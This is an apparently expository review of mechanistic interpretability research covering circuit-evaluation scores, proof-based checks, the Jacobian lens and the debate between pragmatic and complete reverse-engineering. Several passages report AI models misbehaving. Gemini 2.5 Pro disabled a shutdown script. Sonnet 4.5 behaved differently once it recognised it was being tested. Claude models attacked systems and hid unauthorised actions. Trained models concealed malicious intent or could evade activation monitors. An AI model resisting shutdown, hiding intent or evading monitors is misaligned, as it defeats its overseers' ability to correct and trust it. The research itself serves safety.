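Researchers usually estimate a circuit's faithfulness by replacing every signal from outside it and measuring how closely the output still matches the full model's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026). They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models, including the indirect-object task. They compared only circuits of the same size, and called a circuit better if it gave the same answers as the full model more often on new prompts.

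Researchers made small and large changes to known circuits. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on the language-model task. Replacing the signals with zeros made the score much less reliable. In a task about choosing a later year, the error rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the higher-ranked circuit gave the right kind of answer about 26 percentage points less often on average. In one InterpBench network, the score with zeros ranked altered circuits above the known mechanism 71.7% of the time.

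Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that four automated methods had found in the language models. When computed with activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points.

The score probably ranks some pairs wrongly because replacing outside signals changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The researchers chose 100 pairs that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals. In 96 pairs, they found a set of signals that also corrected the ranking on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, so the results show that the missing signals can cause the error, but not that researchers could easily avoid it.

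"Better" is also an imperfect standard here. Geng and colleagues measured how often a circuit agreed with the full model when signals from outside the circuit were replaced with activations from other prompts, and a circuit can do extremely well on this measure without being the one the model's designers built in. When they ran EAP-IG, an automated method, 30 times on each of the ten InterpBench networks, it found between 25 and 30 different circuits per network. In all ten networks, these circuits on average agreed with the full model at least as often as the known mechanism did.

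Circuits that people have found by hand are also unreliable as a standard for judging a recovered algorithm. The published circuit for completing Python documentation agreed with the full model on only 34% of the test.

### Proofs instead of scores

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) propose a check that doesn't require changing the network. They use an explanation of how a network works to prove that it is right at least a certain percentage of the time. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

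A one-layer transformer can be built to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The simplest way to prove how accurate it is would be to run it on all 16,777,216 possible lists and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works. A researcher who discovers that the last position attends mostly to the largest number and copies it can write a proof with fewer checks. If the order of the list is ignored, there are only 4,096 combinations of a last number and a number it could attend to, and another 4,096 of a copied number and a possible answer. The researcher can check these 8,192 values, then use them to calculate the worst case for any list.

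If the explanation is wrong, for example because the model often attends to a smaller number, these checks produce a weak guarantee. A dormant route can't strengthen the guarantee either, because the proof is about the network as it normally runs.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave better guarantees. The main obstacle was noise with no apparent structure. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves out, and these allowances add up across steps until the guarantee is nearly useless. ARC's surprise accounting similarly penalizes an explanation for whatever it leaves unexplained. A short proof doesn't show that an explanation is the only one, since another might lead to an equally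 short proof.

### From built networks to trained ones

A method that fails on a network whose algorithm is already known probably has a serious problem, which is also why the failures on the 6502 processor were informative. Success is harder to interpret, and Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Test networks are easier to explain than trained ones. A person wrote each program, so a short description certainly exists, whereas Llama3-8B appears to do arithmetic with thousands of rules of thumb. Compiled models also store their variables separately and don't need backup heads. InterpBench is more realistic, but its networks were trained to respond correctly to swaps, so they may make methods that use swaps to find circuits look better than they are.

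Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits from automated methods and found that the usual score ranked the worse circuit higher in 18.0% of pairs for ordinary language models and 8.7% for InterpBench. The tasks and models also differed, so realism may not fully explain the gap. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problems they describe might disappear in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this.

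Compiled networks can still provide training data for a decompiler, a model that translates weights back into code. A compiler can turn any number of programs into weights, and *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) trains a decompiler on the resulting pairs. Such a decompiler may not work on weights that came from training, because they lack the patterns that the compiler produces.

When there is no known correct algorithm to compare against, we can still gain confidence in an explanation of a trained model if it correctly predicts something new about the model. For example, Gao and colleagues used their bracket circuit to predict the model's mistakes on long nested lists.

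## Whether complete reverse-engineering is the right aim

People who reverse-engineer software for a living rarely try to understand all of it. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022) records a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert reverse engineer who considers full reverse-engineering a massive waste of time. The binaries he works on are usually a few megabytes to a few hundred megabytes in size. He runs the program on many inputs, guesses how its author would have written it, and reads just enough code to choose between his guesses. Beginners tend to follow every variable through memory. Experts can do that too, but they first find the code that matters.

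One of Yona's examples is cracking Photoshop so that it no longer needs a serial number, which an analyst can do without reading the whole program. When someone enters a wrong number, Photoshop opens an error window by calling a standard function named MessageBoxA. The analyst sets a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place that calls this function, then enters a wrong number. Photoshop pauses at the call that opens the error window. The debugger also shows the call stack, a list of the functions that led to that call, and the analyst can follow it back to the code that checked the number.

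Researchers can work in much the same way on a network when they can produce the behaviour they want to explain. Wang and colleagues started from a visible result, the network's score for "Mary", and traced it backwards. But they had no programmer whose choices they could guess and no standard data formats, both of which help Yona.

Other questions concern the whole system. Someone who wants to know whether a model would ever sabotage its users' code has no specific event, such as an error window, to start from. A single case of sabotage would show that it would, but ruling sabotage out requires accounting for every part of the model, including parts that nobody has read. Analysts who look for hidden functions in an ordinary program can narrow the search. For instance, the program has to call the operating system to send data over a network, so they can inspect every such call. A language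 model's dishonest sentences pass through the same final matrix as its honest ones, so analysts can't narrow the search in the same way.

### Measurable tasks or full understanding

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse-engineering and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of future AI. Nanda and seven colleagues explain the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They choose a measurable task on today's models that stands in for one of these problems, and try the simplest methods first. They don't rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment.

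In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions. The tests found none, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference from its activations while repeating the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know how the model recognises a test, and Nanda said that the field's work on near-complete understanding had been basically useless here.

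The DeepMind team needed even less to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was given maths problems to solve and warned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction to follow. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

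Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of fully understanding networks. Gao led the work on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI but presents this as a personal opinion. He compares full understanding to using a debugger instead of print statements. A print statement shows one value at one point in a program, so a programmer using them has to run many experiments and may still be misled. A debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects a similar benefit when researchers can't answer an important question from a model's behaviour alone, such as whether it is secretly pursuing goals of its own.

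Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. He compares working without that knowledge to fixing broken software by changing settings until it runs again.

The debugger comparison partly supports the other side. Yona uses a debugger so that he can skip most of the program. Interpretability researchers can already pause a network anywhere and read every value, but they often don't know what the values mean.

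Gao also argues that the field is making measurable progress. The heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels in total. In weight-sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that this comparison is between an existing model and new ones trained to be readable. He says that every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests to see any progress.

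A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible under any definition:

- One person would have to hold all of a model's detail in mind. The world is very detailed and models absorb much of that detail, so nobody could.
- The person could look up only the detail needed for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.
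- The person could settle for a good approximate argument. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but says that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice.

The backup heads that Wang and colleagues found illustrate the last point, because they could lead a researcher using an approximate argument to dismiss the name movers as unimportant. The commenter still wants some researchers to pursue full understanding, partly because what they learn may apply better to future AI.

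Another reader, a mathematician, asks whether a model could have an explanation for every small region of its inputs but no single explanation that covers all the regions. Anthropic's circuit graphs fit this pattern so far, since each covers one prompt and they don't easily combine.

ARC's mechanistic estimates avoid the problem of human memory because nobody has to follow them. With such an estimate, ARC could answer the question about sabotage directly with a probability, but it doesn't yet have a good estimate even for its 432-weight network.

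### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's earlier ambition was similar to Gao's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the company's interpretability team used to focus on splitting networks into understandable parts and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

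One reason is that there is now more misbehaviour to explain. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way.

Lindsey also worries that a model's written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens the case for relying on simple methods. DeepMind explained the shutdown problem by reading what Gemini wrote, and the same approach could fail on a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

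The alternative is to monitor activations directly. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about the update, Anthropic doesn't yet consider these methods reliable enough to be its main defence, though they can catch problems that reading the output would miss.

The team has also begun to study what Lindsey calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Yona does something similar when he thinks about a program in C instead of processor registers. A network has no source code, so researchers who describe it in terms of concepts or plans have to show by experiment that the description fits.

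### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is an example of this higher-level work. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a way to turn an activation from the middle of a model into a list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for a layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream there would change the final residual stream, at the same position and at every later one. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

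J = average of (change in final residual stream ÷ change in residual stream at this layer)

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and apply the model's own final matrix, W_U:

scores = W_U · norm(J·h)

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, and the final matrix treats the first as the score of "cat" and the second as the score of "dog". An activation h in an early layer is (3, 1). The logit lens, an older method, applies the final matrix directly to h and gives "cat". The Jacobian lens first multiplies h by J. If the layers in between usually swap the two entries, J swaps them too, so J·h is (1, 3) and the Jacobian lens gives "dog".

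Averaging over many prompts separates what an activation represents from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. A representation of a dog might raise the score of "four" when the question is about legs and "bark" when it is about sounds. These effects vary from prompt to prompt, but a general tendency to say "dog" remains in the average.

The words don't have to appear in the prompt or the answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report these examples:

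| Situation | Words from the lens |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 counts to five after a request to count and "introspect deeply" | "halfway", "done", "consciousness" |
| A model is in an alignment test | "fake", "fictional" |
| A model has learned to exploit biases in the system that scored its training | "reward", "bias" |
| A model has a tendency to write malicious code | "secretly", "trick" |

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these representations. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down. Removing the representations of "fake" and "fictional" sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

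In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations of words such as "ethical" and "honest" largely undid the improvement. The researchers had predicted this effect from their account of how the model reasons, so it is stronger evidence than a list of plausible words.

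The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models are far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the lens may still work well on large models, but the result is a reason to test it on any model before using it there.

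Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trace part of the noise to a few kinds of position that distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it more reliably found the intermediate values that a model uses in its reasoning.

A comment on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the lens finds a network's variables but not its algorithm. In the Dallas example, it might show "Texas" at a middle layer, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. The lens also can't show that nothing is hidden. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues find that most of a model's features lie outside the part the lens reads, so the model could be planning a trick even if "trick" isn't on the list.

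### What AI agents can do

No person can read hundreds of thousands of neurons for every token, but AI agents might be able to. Agents already write descriptions of neurons, as in the Goodfire study by Tigges and colleagues. Cammarata recalls that an automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. His estimates today are much higher, which he credits to better tools and newer models, although the measures differ. He now wants researchers to use agents to run large-scale experiments on neurons and circuits. Sina says agents at Anthropic have made early progress in locating the parts of a model involved in some alignment problems.

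Stronger evidence comes from a neighbouring field. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known problems in a model, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, and tested it in runs of about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

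But those agents could test their methods on public benchmarks. The agents that recovered circuit designs from netlists had an even better check, a program that proved each answer right or wrong. Interpretability researchers have neither for most questions. Explanations of random networks can get automated scores as high as explanations of trained ones, so agents that try to maximise such a score could produce a huge number of convincing but wrong explanations.

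Decompilation tools can recognise standard library functions, and automated tools might do something similar for networks. Nanda suggests training a small model on one behaviour, working out its mechanism, and then scanning a large model for the same pattern. He calls a match non-rigorous evidence. The method would work only if large and small networks solve the same problem in similar ways. Software analysts can often assume a comparable similarity between programs, because many programs contain copies of the same library.

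Agents would also change the argument about human memory, since a person could ask an agent about a model instead of knowing every detail. The commenter on Gao's post excludes answers that simply delegate the work to another system. That seems too strict for most questions, since engineers routinely delegate work to decompilers. The exclusion matters more when the question is whether an AI is hiding something, because the agent that answers might be hiding something too.

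tsogt (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If so, people could use an older model that they have more reason to trust. Even then, the stronger model might contain concepts that the weaker one lacks, and these could be the most important ones to find.

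### The case against the pragmatic turn

A supporter of Gao's position argues in the comments that pragmatic methods have a built-in limit, because most of them find a warning sign inside the model and then use it to change the model. If developers train a model until "trick" no longer appears in its activations, the model may become honest, or it may plan its tricks in a form the lens can't read. Developers can reduce this risk by using the sign only to compare training methods, but selecting the methods that look best still favours any that hide the problem. The supporter thinks a full explanation would help developers correct the cause instead of just removing the sign, and might be harder for a model to evade.

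Another objection is that nobody can plan a major discovery by asking what it will be good for. Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before he had the theory, and he would have looked unproductive if he had been required to prove the value of his research within two weeks. Nanda's team aims to check its exploratory projects at that interval. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity without such limits, but it thinks too many already do, because they enjoy that kind of work. Defenders of the pragmatic approach add that most progress in any field comes from small improvements.

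Some companies are still interested in detailed mechanisms. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI talked with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The two sides also disagree about how much time there is. Gao's supporter would call research promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Anthropic now prioritizes work that could produce them within 18 months. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could accept every argument for full understanding and still choose the shorter-term work, unless they expected AI agents to do most of those ten years' research much faster.
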